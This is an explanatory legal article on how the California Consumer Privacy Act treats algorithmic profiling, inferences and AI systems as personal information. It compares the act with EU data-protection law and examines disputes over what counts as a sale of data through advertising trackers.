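# The California Consumer Privacy Act and Algorithmic Profiling: What the Law Covers, Why Its Scope Is Disputed, and How It Compares with European Law

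## How the law came about, whom it covers and what rights it gives

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA) is a state law that gives residents of California rights over the information companies hold about them. A resident can find out what a company has collected, tell the company to delete it, and stop the company from selling it. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's privacy regulator, calls the CCPA the first comprehensive consumer privacy law in the United States. Federal privacy law instead covers particular sectors, with separate statutes for medical records, bank data and credit reports.

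The CCPA also affects algorithmic profiling, the automated processing of personal information to evaluate a person or predict something about them, such as whether they will repay a loan. The 2018 text counted the inferences in a profile as personal information but gave people no right to refuse profiling or automated decisions. A 2020 ballot measure directed regulators to write rules on automated decisions, which companies must follow from 1 January 2027. Companies and privacy advocates have disagreed throughout about how much profiling the law covers.

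### From ballot initiative to statute

Californians can put a proposed law directly to the voters if they gather enough signatures. In 2017 Californians for Consumer Privacy, a group led by Alastair Mactaggart, drafted a privacy initiative, and by June 2018 it had enough signatures to qualify for the November ballot. Legislators had a reason to act before the vote, because the Legislature has little freedom to amend a law that voters have passed. They negotiated a less restrictive bill with the group, which agreed to withdraw its initiative in return.

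A clause near the end of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 375* (2018) sets out the bargain, under which the act would take effect only if the sponsors withdrew the initiative. Both chambers approved the bill on 28 June 2018, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it the same day. LegiScan's *Votes* page for the bill lists votes of 36 to 0 in the Senate and 73 to 0 in the Assembly. Parts of the text seem hastily drafted. The clause on adjusting the revenue threshold for inflation refers to section 1798.106, which the act did not contain, and the list of traits that a profile might reflect includes "preferences" twice. Amendments followed in September 2018 and October 2019.

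The Cambridge Analytica scandal helped this effort, which was already under way. The state had approved the initiative's official wording in December 2017, and news that the data-mining firm had misused the personal data of tens of millions of people broke in March 2018. Legislators cited the scandal in the act's findings as a reason people now wanted more control over their data.

The CCPA took effect on 1 January 2020, and the state's Attorney General could enforce it from 1 July 2020, as Lazzarotti noted in *California Attorney General Issues CCPA FAQs*. In November 2020 voters approved Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), by 56.23% to 43.77%. The CPRA amended the CCPA rather than creating a separate law, so "the CCPA" now means the amended version. The CPRA added new consumer rights and set up a regulator with a five-member board, the California Privacy Protection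 Agency, now also called CalPrivacy. The legislature cannot repeal the CPRA and may amend it only in ways that further its purpose. Some of the CPRA's provisions became operative in December 2020, but the new consumer rights began on 1 January 2023.

### Who must comply, and whom the law protects

Most of the CCPA's duties fall on a "business", meaning a for-profit company that does business in California, collects personal information about Californians (or has someone else collect it), and decides why and how to process that information. The company does not need an office in the state, but it must meet at least one of three thresholds, which Proposition 24 and later inflation adjustments have changed.

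| Threshold | 2018 text | Current law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual gross revenue | Over $25 million | $26.625 million or more |
| Volume of data in a year | Buys, receives, sells or shares information on 50,000 or more consumers, households or devices | Buys, sells or shares information on 100,000 or more consumers or households |
| Source of revenue | 50% or more from selling personal information | 50% or more from selling or sharing personal information |

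The volume threshold changed the most. Under the 2018 wording, a company could meet it just by receiving data for commercial purposes, and each device counted towards the total. A website that logged about 137 new Californian devices a day would have reached the threshold of 50,000 in a year. Proposition 24 doubled the threshold to 100,000 and stopped counting devices and data that a company only received, which probably exempted many small websites.

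A company has to meet only one threshold, so the law can cover quite different companies. A restaurant chain with $30 million in revenue is a business under the law even if it never sells a customer's data. A data broker sells information about people it has no direct relationship with. One that takes in only $2 million a year is also a business if most of that comes from selling personal information. The revenue threshold changes with consumer prices every two years. The agency must post each new figure by 15 January of the year it takes effect, according to the statutory text in the legal database Counsel Stack. The next figure is due in January 2027.

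A "consumer" is any natural person who resides in California, including one who is temporarily elsewhere, and need not have bought anything. A temporary exemption for data about employees, job applicants and business contacts expired on 31 December 2022, so they now have the same rights as customers. This matters for profiling because employers also use software to screen and rate people.

Responsibility for data that leaves the business depends on who receives it. A service provider processes personal information on the business's behalf, under a written contract that forbids it to use the information for its own purposes. The California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* page gives payment card processors and shipping companies as examples. A third party is, roughly, any other outside recipient. The right to stop sales applies to transfers to third parties, and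 a business can generally keep using its service providers after a consumer opts out. Consumers must send their requests to the business itself, and a service provider may refuse them. The Attorney General concedes that it can be difficult or impossible to work out which business a service provider is working for.

The CCPA's definition of a business excludes some large holders of personal data. Government bodies and many nonprofits fall outside it because, as the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* explain, they do not operate for the financial benefit of owners. A welfare office that scores claimants for fraud risk therefore has no duties as a business under the CCPA, though other laws may apply.

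Other exemptions cover data that federal law already regulates, including patient information under the federal health-privacy rules (HIPAA), information that financial institutions handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, and information for consumer credit reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. These exemptions mostly apply to the data rather than the whole company, so a bank may be exempt for its customers' account records and still owe CCPA rights to its job applicants. But much of the data used in ordinary lending decisions remains under federal law.

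### The rights

The amended law gives consumers six main rights:

- The right to know what personal information a business has collected, where it came from, why the business uses it and what kinds of third party receive it.
- The right to delete personal information, with exceptions such as records that the business must keep by law.
- The right to correct inaccurate personal information.
- The right to opt out of the sale of personal information, or of its "sharing", which means passing it to a third party for advertising based on a person's activity across different businesses.
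- The right to limit the use of sensitive personal information, such as precise location, health or genetic data, to purposes like providing a service the consumer asked for.
- The right to equal treatment, so that a business may not retaliate against someone who uses the other rights.

Businesses have 45 days to answer a request to know, delete or correct, and can extend that by another 45. They have at most 15 business days to act on a request to opt out or to limit the use of sensitive data. Under an exception to the equal-treatment right that dates from the 2018 text, a business may charge a different price or offer a different level of service if the difference is reasonably related to the value of the consumer's data.

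Consumers must act to use any of these rights except equal treatment. A business does not generally need permission to collect or analyse personal information, and it may continue until someone objects. Children are the main exception. A business that knows a consumer is under 16 may not sell that child's information without prior consent, which must come from a parent if the child is under 13. Even without a request, businesses must tell people what they collect and why, and their use of the data must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to a purpose that the consumer would expect or has agreed to, or one compatible with the consumer's expectations.

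From 1 January 2027, the right to delete will also cover data that a business obtained from third parties. Until now it has covered only information that the business collected from the consumer, so a retailer that bought extra details about its customers from a data broker could keep them after a deletion request. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill that closes this gap, SB 923, on 27 September 2026. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026), businesses routinely add third-party data to their records. They may keep a suppression list so that they do not add the deleted data again the next time they buy data.

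Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1542, which would have banned the sale and sharing of sensitive personal information outright, according to lawyers at McDermott Will & Schulte in Legal 500's *California's Fall 2026 Privacy Roundup* (2026). He supported the bill's aim but called the ban "a step too far", so consumers who want to restrict such uses must still ask.

### Who enforces the law

Under the 2018 text, only the Attorney General could bring a case over most violations, and a company was in breach only if it failed to fix the problem within 30 days of being notified. Proposition 24 removed that guaranteed grace period and gave the new agency power to investigate, audit and fine companies. The agency and the Attorney General now share enforcement. The basic maximum fine rose from $2,500 to $2,663 per violation in 2025, according to Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines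 and penalties for 2025* (2024), and intentional violations carry a higher maximum.

Individuals can sue under the CCPA only over certain data breaches. The thief must have taken particular kinds of unencrypted information, such as a name together with a social security number, and the business must have failed to maintain reasonable security. A successful claimant recovers actual losses or an amount set under the law, whichever is greater. The 2018 text set that amount at $100 to $750 per incident, and Orrick puts the current maximum at $799. Someone who believes that a company has ignored an opt-out or mishandled a profile can complain to the agency or the Attorney General, but neither office represents individuals or has to act on a complaint.

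Recent penalties have reached millions of dollars. On 17 November 2026 the agency announced a $1.55 million fine against the car-rental company Hertz. Its enforcement staff alleged that Hertz failed to process opt-out preference signals, which are browser or device settings that tell each site not to sell or share the user's data. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) also lists a $2.975 million fine against Federal Express and a $12.75 million penalty that the agency, the Attorney General and district attorneys secured against General Motors over data from connected cars. None of these cases could have been based on the duties for automated decisions, because businesses do not yet have to comply with them.

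### The European counterpart

People most often compare the CCPA with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR protects people whose personal data an organisation in the EU processes. It also covers organisations elsewhere if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor what those people do there. Citizenship and formal residence do not matter. The protected person is called the data subject, and the organisation that determines the purposes and means of the processing is called the controller. California's definition of a business uses almost the same phrase about purposes and means, but the GDPR has no revenue or volume threshold, and public bodies and charities can be controllers too. The two laws also have different defaults, since under the GDPR a controller needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract,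 before it processes any personal data.

### What became binding when

California's rules are taking effect in stages. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people, such as on jobs or loans, must comply with new duties, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*. The Opt Me Out Act requires browsers to offer an opt-out preference signal from the same day. The agency's *CalPrivacy Annual Report 2025* describes the act as the first state law of its kind. Summaries of risk assessments are due by April 2028, and certificates of cybersecurity audits are due between April 2028 and April 2030, depending on a company's revenue.

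| Date | What became, or becomes, binding |
| --- | --- |
| 28 June 2018 | Nothing yet; the governor signs the CCPA |
| 1 January 2020 | The original rights, including those to know, delete and opt out of sale; enforcement from 1 July |
| 1 January 2023 | Proposition 24's new rights to correct, to opt out of sharing and to limit sensitive data; full coverage of employees and job applicants |
| 1 January 2025 | Higher revenue threshold, fines and breach damages, in line with inflation |
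| 1 January 2026 | The agency's new regulations, including the duty to assess privacy risks |
| 1 January 2027 | Duties for automated decisions; deletion of data from third parties; opt-out signals in browsers |

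## Personal information and the inferences drawn from it

The CCPA's rights apply only to "personal information", which is anything that identifies or describes a particular consumer or household, or that a business could reasonably connect with one, even indirectly. The statute's long list of examples includes names, purchase records, browsing history, location and employment details. It also includes inferences that a business draws from any of the listed information "to create a profile about a consumer" reflecting traits such as preferences, attitudes or intelligence. These inferences can be assumptions as well as conclusions. The clause on inferences dates from the 2018 text, and the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024) kept it when amending the definition.

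The clause matters because a profile consists mostly of a company's inferences. An online shop may have only a customer's name, address and past orders, but from these it can infer labels such as "new parent", "short of money" or "about to move house", which may affect the offers and prices she sees. If the CCPA covered only what people supply, a customer who asked for her file would get her address and order history but not the labels.

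In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) measured how much a language model can infer about users from text that does not state the facts outright. They collected complete ChatGPT histories, with consent, from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages that a filter flagged as describing the user's age, gender, religion, ethnicity or family role. They had an open-weights model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, guess the country, gender and age bracket of 1,057 users. Its accuracy, where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The first 5% of a user's history contained most of the signal for country and gender.

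### The Attorney General's 2022 opinion

Attorney General Rob Bonta and his deputy Susan Duncan Lee concluded in March 2022 that consumers have a right to see inferences that a business generates itself, unless the business can show that an exception applies (Bonta and Lee, 2022, *Opinion No. 20-303*). They were answering a question from Kevin Kiley, a member of the State Assembly. Even a business that accepted that the clause covers inferences could have doubted that it had to disclose its own, because the right to know applies to information that a business has "collected", and a company that computes a score has arguably not collected it from anyone.

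They began by taking a two-part test from the definition. The business must have drawn the inference from the kinds of information on the statute's list, and it must use the inference to create a profile, which they took to mean predicting "a salient consumer characteristic". Their examples of inferences were "married", "homeowner" and "likely voter". The source of the underlying data makes no difference, because the list does not distinguish between what a consumer supplied, what a business bought from a broker and what it found in public records.

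Some inferences fail the profile part of the test. Bonta and Lee gave the example of a business that combines a customer's details with online postal information to find a nine-digit zip code for a delivery. If the business then deletes the code and never uses it to identify the customer or predict anything about them, it has no inference to disclose. The deletion matters because a code kept with the customer's name would be part of a postal address, which is already on the list. A business that used the code to guess the customer's income would also have to disclose the guess.

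Bonta and Lee also rejected the argument that a business never "collects" an inference it makes in-house. They replied that the right to know covers information collected "about" a consumer, not only information collected "from" the consumer. An inference that a business creates about someone becomes part of the information it has collected about that person.

This reply settles where the information may come from but does not fully explain how creating information amounts to collecting it. The CCPA defines collecting as buying, renting, gathering, obtaining, receiving or accessing information, and Bonta and Lee do not discuss that definition. "Obtaining" could cover a computed score, though the word fits only loosely. The narrower reading also has an odd result, because a shop that bought the label "likely voter" from a data broker would have to disclose it, while the broker that created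 it would not.

The opinion also relied on the law's purpose. Legislators had cited Cambridge Analytica, which used Facebook data to infer people's political leanings and target them with advertising. Bonta and Lee pointed to research that used phone data to predict friendships with 95% accuracy, and habits such as letting a phone's battery run out to help predict creditworthiness. They concluded that inferences appear to be "at the heart of the problems" the CCPA addresses. A reading that excluded most inferences would be hard to reconcile with that history.

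California courts do not have to follow such an opinion, but the Attorney General's *Legal Opinions of the Attorney General* page notes that they have given these opinions "great respect" and "great weight". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Attorney General Issues Opinion Interpreting "Inferences" Under CCPA*, a law firm's commentary, adds that judges have found them persuasive where no controlling authority exists. A company that withholds its inferences therefore takes a real risk, though it could still win in court.

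### Trade secrets

Companies had argued while the Attorney General was writing the first CCPA regulations that disclosing inferences could expose their trade secrets. Bonta and Lee answered that nobody had given the office a concrete example. A company's algorithm might be a trade secret, but the right to know covers only what the algorithm produced about the person asking. A lender could have to tell an applicant that it had labelled her "likely to miss payments" without showing her the formula. (The separate rules on automated decisions deal with access to a decision's logic.)

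They did not rule out that an inference could be a trade secret, and they agreed that the CCPA does not require a business to reveal one. But under California law, the business would have the burden of proving that the information has economic value because others do not know it, and that the business has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A business that refuses a request must also explain what kind of information it is withholding and why. A blanket claim of "trade secret" or "proprietary information" would not be enough.

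Companies might have a better trade-secret argument about inferences in bulk. A single label reveals little about the model behind it, but a competitor that gathered disclosures from thousands of consumers might be able to reconstruct part of the model. Reverse engineering is not an improper way to learn a secret under California's trade-secret law, so the company might have no claim against that competitor. The opinion leaves such questions to the facts of each case.

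### How the definition handles hard cases

Suppose a shop notices that a customer has started buying unscented lotion and certain vitamins, and gives her a pregnancy score of 0.8. The score is personal information because it predicts something about her and is drawn from purchase records, which are on the statute's list. It probably also counts as sensitive health information, so she could tell the shop to limit its use. The right to limit has an exception for sensitive data that a business handles without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer, but the exception would not apply here because the shop uses the score to infer whether she is pregnant.

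The score is still information about the customer if she is not pregnant, because the definition does not require an inference to be true. Bonta and Lee note that wrong or outdated labels about matters like pregnancy or addiction can be especially painful. The right to correct is harder to use against a score than against a misspelt name. A well-calibrated score of 0.8 means that about eight in ten customers with that score are pregnant, so one customer who is not pregnant does not show that the score was wrong. She has a better case if the shop has turned the score into the label "pregnant". Under the agency's rules, a business may refuse a correction if, considering all the circumstances, the disputed information is more likely than not accurate.

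A business can also refuse to correct information if doing so would take disproportionate effort, but California Privacy Protection Agency regulations limit this exception. If the business uses or sells the disputed information and the consumer could lose services or opportunities because of a refusal, the harm to the consumer may outweigh the burden on the business.

Wrong inferences can also affect some groups more than others. In Zaman and Garimella's study, the model misclassified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. In its stated reasons, the model treated technical topics as a sign that the user was male and contemporary interests as a sign of youth. A woman who writes software could use the CCPA to correct her own record, but her request would not change how the model classifies other women.

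Inferences drawn from public records are more contentious. The CCPA excludes "publicly available" information from its definition of personal information, so it does not cover a property deed in a county's files. Bonta and Lee nevertheless concluded that a business must disclose an inference it draws from such records, for example "likely to sell within a year". Davis Wright Tremaine objected that they had ignored a conflict with the exclusion. The firm argued that it makes sense to treat an inference like the information it is drawn from, which in this case is not personal information.

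The text allows either reading. The inference clause refers to information "identified in this subdivision", which could mean the categories on the list, such as property records, or only those items that still count as personal information after the exclusions. Bonta and Lee's reading fits the law's purpose better, because a prediction can reveal something that no public record contains. The issue has become more important since 2018. The exclusion then covered only government records, but Proposition 24 extended it to information from widely distributed media and to anything a person has disclosed to someone without restricting the audience. If the opinion is right, the law can therefore cover a personality score a company derives from an unrestricted social media post even when it doesn't cover the post itself.

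Household scores are also personal information, but consumers have fewer rights over them. The general definition covers information about a household, which the statute defines as a group of consumers who live at the same address and share devices or services. A data company's score for how likely a family is to buy a new car is therefore personal information, even though the inference clause mentions only profiles about a consumer. Proposition 24 exempted household data from the rights to know, delete and correct, but not from the right to opt out of sale. The exemption was probably made because one member could otherwise use those rights to see or erase information about another. A person who lives alone is not a "group", so a score for that address is a score about that person.

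A model of a group falls outside the CCPA's definition of personal information as long as nobody applies it to an individual. A shop might find that 60% of customers who buy a certain mix of products have a baby within six months. The CCPA treats this finding as aggregate consumer information, which it excludes if the business has removed individual identities and nobody could reasonably link the result to a consumer or household. Once the shop uses the finding to score a particular customer, it makes an inference about her. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the opinion left open whether inferences drawn from aggregate data count. In practice, the shop needs to know what this customer bought to apply the pattern to her, and the definition lists purchases as personal information.

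Companies can also try to take data outside the definition by removing names. The CCPA excludes "deidentified" information, but only if nobody could reasonably use it to infer information about a particular consumer or link it to one. The company must also publicly commit not to reidentify the data and bind recipients to the same rules. Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that removing explicit details from chat logs may not meet the first condition, since a model could still infer the writer's gender and country. A company could argue that the unnamed writer of a chat log is not yet a "particular consumer", but that argument weakens as the model infers more details, because fewer people match all of them.

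### Deletion and the 2026 change

The law let consumers see information collected "about" them, which helped them see inferences, but the right to delete originally covered only information collected "from" them. That includes behaviour the business observes, such as clicks on its own website, but on a natural reading it does not include labels from a broker or scores the business computes. Some lawyers read the law more generously, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine assumed that consumers could also delete inferences the business made itself.

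The gap affected only deletion requests. According to CalPrivacy's *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026), businesses already had to answer access, correction and opt-out requests for data from third parties. A customer could therefore learn that a shop had bought an estimate of her income, correct it and stop the shop from selling it, but could not make the shop delete it.

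From 1 January 2027, SB 923 extends the right to information collected "from or about the consumer", according to the text published by CalMatters (2026). The act never mentions inferences, and courts have yet to apply it, but the better reading is that it covers them. Inferences fall within the act if "collected about" has the meaning that Bonta and Lee gave it in the right to know. The Legislature chose the wording that the 2022 opinion had relied on, and it declared that the right should apply to all personal information about the consumer, whatever the source. A company could still object that the act's findings describe the gap only in terms of data from third parties.

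Several business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it to let a business stop using the data for most purposes instead of deleting it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 923 (Becker)* (2026) analysis rejected this because Proposition 24 had given consumers separate rights to deletion and opt-out. California is stricter than many states on this point. Sixteen others let companies opt a person out of further processing instead of deleting third-party data, according to Sourcepoint's *California's 2027 Privacy Bills Explained (SB 923, SB 690, and AB 2561)* (2026).

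One exception to deletion lets a business keep information for purely internal uses that fit what consumers would expect from their relationship with the business and the context in which they provided the information. A streaming service might argue that its customers expect it to keep a profile of their tastes for recommendations. That argument would be harder to make for a secret score of how much each customer is willing to pay. Deletion also does not stop a business from drawing the same inference again from a customer's later purchases.

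The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the exclusion for publicly available information also remains and lets businesses keep data they have scraped from the internet. Another bill before the committee that day, SB 435, proposed to narrow the exclusion. But if Bonta and Lee are right about public records, a business would have to delete the inferences it drew from scraped pages even if it kept the pages.

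### AI systems that can output personal information

Since January 2025 the CCPA has specified that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed files and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". AB 1008 made this change. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, compared text-generating AI to data compression, according to Mondaq's *California Legislature Clarifies Privacy Obligations for AI Models*. A compressed file looks nothing like the original document, but anyone with the right software can recover the document from it.

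The agency's staff saw the amendment as a restatement of existing law. In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney (2024) advised the board to support the bill because people's rights to see, correct and delete their information already applied inside AI systems. Her memo cited researchers at Indiana University who gave ChatGPT's programming interface the names and email addresses of some *New York Times* reporters. Later queries could produce names and addresses of that kind.

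Industry groups disagreed. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, asked the governor to veto the bill. It called the treatment of AI systems as a format of personal information "inaccurate and misleading" and argued that the bill would create uncertainty where none had existed. The technical objection is that a language model does not keep a file on each person. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, to make the model better at predicting the next piece of text. A model may be able to state someone's birthday even though none of its weights records it.

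The dispute affects what a company must do when someone asks it to delete their data. Francis, Do and Gray explain in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that if the information exists only in the training data and the outputs, a company can remove it from the data and filter it out of the outputs. If the information exists in the model itself, filtering might not be enough, and the filter would have to keep a copy of the details it blocks. Making a model forget one person is still difficult. Companies that buy or license models could also take on the duties that come with buying a database of personal information.

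The drafting history favours the less demanding reading. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)*, records that an earlier version referred to "the model weights of artificial neural networks". The final text refers only to AI "systems", which can include the filters and interface around a model. Francis and colleagues point to a legislative analysis suggesting that a company could comply by filtering a system's inputs and outputs, leaving the person out of the training data, or adjusting the model to stop it producing the information. All of these methods aim to control what the system outputs. The agency, the Attorney General and the courts will make the final decision.

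The amendment is hardest to apply to systems that make inferences. For example, a model might use a customer's records to estimate the probability that she will cancel her subscription. That estimate is personal information, so the model literally fits the description of a system "capable of outputting" it. But before the model runs on her records, it may contain nothing about her to delete. The amendment describes formats in which personal information "can exist", so the more natural reading is that the system must already contain some information about the person.

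European regulators have faced the same question. In 2023 the Danish data protection authority assumed in its guidance that a model is not in itself personal data, even though some attacks can recover information about people in the training data. Hamburg's authority argued in 2024 that language models do not store personal data, because training turns text into abstract mathematical representations. The technology lawyer David Rosenthal argued that the answer depends on who is using the model and whether that user could reasonably identify someone from the output. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that the answer depends on the model. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, directly or through queries, is insignificant.

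### Inferences in European law

The GDPR has no clause on inferences. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so the EU's Court of Justice has had to decide when a conclusion about someone "relates to" them.

The court took a narrow view in *YS and Others* (2014). Applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal document in which an official had analysed their cases. The court held that the facts about each applicant in the document were personal data but that the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the right of access exists so that people can check that data about them are accurate and lawfully processed. An applicant could not check and correct a legal analysis as they could a date of birth.

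*Nowak* (2017) was much broader. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked for his script. The court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. It reasoned that information can include opinions and assessments, and that it relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. An examiner's comments are linked to the candidate in all three ways. The same reasoning would cover a shop's pregnancy score, which describes a customer and exists to influence how the shop treats her. But the court added that the right to rectification does not let a candidate correct wrong answers after the exam.

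In *OT* (2022) the court considered inferences that other people could draw. Lithuanian law required certain officials and heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online. The published parts could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader might deduce the person's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing such data counts as processing sensitive data, because the GDPR's stricter rules also cover information that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait.

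These cases give inferences at least as much protection as the CCPA does, and often more. *Nowak* reaches roughly the same result as Bonta and Lee did in California, but doesn't require the inference to form part of a profile. *OT* has a larger practical effect. Under it, a European shop that infers pregnancy from purchases would generally need the customer's explicit consent or another specific legal ground for handling health data. In California, the shop could usually use the inference until the customer told it to limit that use.

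### The case for a right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that this protection is weaker than it looks. They called inferences "economy class" personal data because the rights to know about, correct, delete and object to personal data all apply less fully to them. In both *YS* and *Nowak*, the court treated data protection law as a way to check the information behind an assessment and was reluctant to let people use it to challenge the assessment itself. If a bank wrongly considers someone unreliable, that person may therefore be able to see the label and correct the data behind it, but have no right to make the bank draw a reasonable conclusion from that data.

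"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" (2019) proposed a new right covering high-risk inferences, which are hard to verify, are used in important decisions, and either invade privacy or could damage a person's reputation. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference and why the inference is relevant to the decision, and show that its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could later challenge an unreasonable inference. For example, a lender that wanted to judge applicants by how often their phone batteries run out would have to justify doing so, even if this did predict repayment.

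Other scholars think existing law already provides some of this protection. Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Opinions Can Be Incorrect (in Our Opinion)!* (2020) that the GDPR's accuracy requirement applies to opinions as well as facts. European regulators also take the position, in their guidelines on profiling, that people can ask a company to correct or erase a profile or score, not only the data that went into it. If courts agree, a new right would add less than Wachter and Mittelstadt expected, though it would still require companies to justify an inference before anyone complained.

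In *The Law of Everything* (2018), Nadezhda Purtova warned that such a broad idea of personal data could eventually make data protection law apply to almost everything, with duties too heavy for anyone to meet. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal partly avoids this problem because it would apply only to high-risk inferences. Someone would still have to decide which inferences are high-risk and how reliable they must be.

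An overall accuracy figure would be a poor guide to reliability because it can hide errors like those Zaman and Garimella found for women. A useful test would have to check error rates for each group that a decision affects, which a company can do only if it knows who belongs to each group. To treat people fairly, the company might therefore have to collect or infer more sensitive information about them.

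## Selling and sharing personal data

The 2018 text gave people control over their profiles mainly through the right to stop a business from selling their personal information. Because inferences count as personal information, a shop that receives such a request must stop selling its guesses about a customer as well as her name and purchases. The protection this right gives depends on what counts as a sale, which companies and privacy advocates argued about for years, mostly in relation to online advertising.

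### What counted as a sale in 2018

The California Legislature's *CA AB375* defines selling as a business passing a consumer's personal information to another business or a third party "for monetary or other valuable consideration".

The first part is very broad. Besides selling, it lists renting, releasing, disclosing, transferring and "making available", whether in writing, aloud or electronically. A shop that lets another company search its customer database, or read data directly from customers' browsers, has arguably made the information available even if it never hands over a file.

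The second part leaves out most service providers, because their contracts limit what they may do with the data. A separate exception covers transfers to a service provider that needs the information for a listed "business purpose", such as processing payments, as long as the business has given notice and the provider does not sell the data. Other exceptions cover customer records that change hands in a merger or bankruptcy, and cases where customers deliberately use a business to deal with a third party. Merely hovering over a piece of content, or closing it, does not count as deliberate use.

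"Consideration", in the third part, is a contract law term for what one side gives in exchange for what the other provides. It does not have to be money. Two shops that swap customer lists have each made a sale, because each receives a list in exchange for its own. A shop that gives records to the police under a warrant has not made a sale, because it gets nothing in exchange. The act does not define "valuable consideration", which made it unclear whether a company had sold data when it sent the data out and got a useful service back.

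### How tracking code moves data

Suppose a woman is looking at prams on a shop's website. The shop has added an advertising company's code to its pages so that it can show adverts to people who left without buying. Such code is often called a pixel, because early versions loaded an invisible image one pixel in size. It typically works like this:

1. Her browser asks the shop's server for a page. The page that comes back includes an instruction to fetch code from the advertising company.
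2. Her browser contacts the advertising company's server, which receives her IP address, some details of her device and usually the address of the shop's site. If the company has already stored a cookie (a small file with an identification number) in her browser, the browser sends that too unless its settings block it.
3. The code runs and reports what she does, for example that she viewed a pram and put it in her basket. Some shops also have it send a scrambled version of her email address, which the company can match to an account.
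4. The advertising company adds these events to its profile of her and may infer that she is expecting a baby.
5. She later opens a news site that works with the same company. The company recognises her and shows her the pram again. It may also send her details to other companies that want to bid for the advertising space.

The browser sends the data directly to the advertising company, so the shop may never hold it. But the shop chose to put the code on the page, which fits "making available". The data can be personal even without a name, because the 2018 text includes cookies, pixel tags and IP addresses in its list of identifiers.

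A sale could therefore happen as soon as the browser reports her visit to the advertising company. The shop would be the seller, although it only built the page. Another sale could happen when the advertising company sends her details to bidders, and the advertising company would then be the seller.

### The argument over payment in kind

Large platforms and advertisers had two main arguments that the shop does not sell personal data. The first was that nobody pays the shop for data, and the shop itself pays for its adverts. The second was that the advertising company is the shop's service provider. The 2018 text gave this second argument some support by including "advertising or marketing services" and "analytic services" in its list of business purposes. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2019 that Facebook did not think it had to change its web tracking to comply with the new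 law.

Privacy advocates, and later the Attorney General, answered that the shop gets something of value in return, whether free or cheaper statistics about its visitors or the chance to advertise to them elsewhere. They also argued that an advertising company cannot be a service provider if it uses one shop's data to build profiles that help its other clients, because a service provider's contract must forbid that.

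The argument that a sale requires money is weak, since the definition includes "or other valuable consideration". The exceptions also suggest that money is not required. Businesses normally pay their service providers, so if a sale required someone to pay the business, legislators would have had little need to exempt transfers to service providers. They also exempted businesses that share a consumer's identifier only to tell others that she has opted out, which would be odd if a sale required money.

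Advertisers had a better argument about transfers that help a company do its job. The 2018 text requires businesses to publish separate lists of the kinds of information they have sold and the kinds they have disclosed for a business purpose. Legislators therefore expected that some useful disclosures would not be sales. Suppose the shop pays full price for a service that counts how many people bought a pram after seeing an advert, and the provider then deletes the data. The provider needs the data to do the work, so it is hard to see the data as payment.

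The answer should mostly depend on what the recipient may do with the data. If it can add the pram visit to its own profile of the woman and use that profile for other advertisers, it has gained something valuable, and the shop has probably received a better or cheaper service in return. If an enforceable contract forbids this, the service-provider exception should apply.

Companies differed on whether their data sharing counted as selling. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting the Fog*, examined the privacy policies of 95 of the most popular websites in the United States in February 2021, more than a year after the law took effect. Many companies said they did not "sell" personal information, while others with apparently similar practices acknowledged that theirs might count as sales. The study could compare only the practices described in the policies, and some of these companies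 may have had different contracts. The researchers also surveyed 364 Californian consumers and found that the inconsistent wording made it harder for people to understand what companies did with their data.

In November 2026, agency staff recommended guidance saying that a privacy policy must state definitely whether the business sold or shared personal information in the past 12 months (Zhao and Shaikh, 2026, *Notices & Disclosures*). A company could then no longer say only that some of its practices "may" count as a sale.

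### The Sephora settlement

On 24 August 2022, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora. It was the Attorney General's first settlement under the CCPA, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026).

Sephora let other companies put tracking software on its website and in its app. According to the Attorney General, these companies could see what kind of computer a shopper used, which eyeliner or prenatal vitamins she put in her basket, and her precise location. Sephora told customers that it did not sell personal information and gave them no "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link. It also ignored opt-out signals from shoppers' browsers. Sephora did not fix these problems within the 30-day grace period that then applied.

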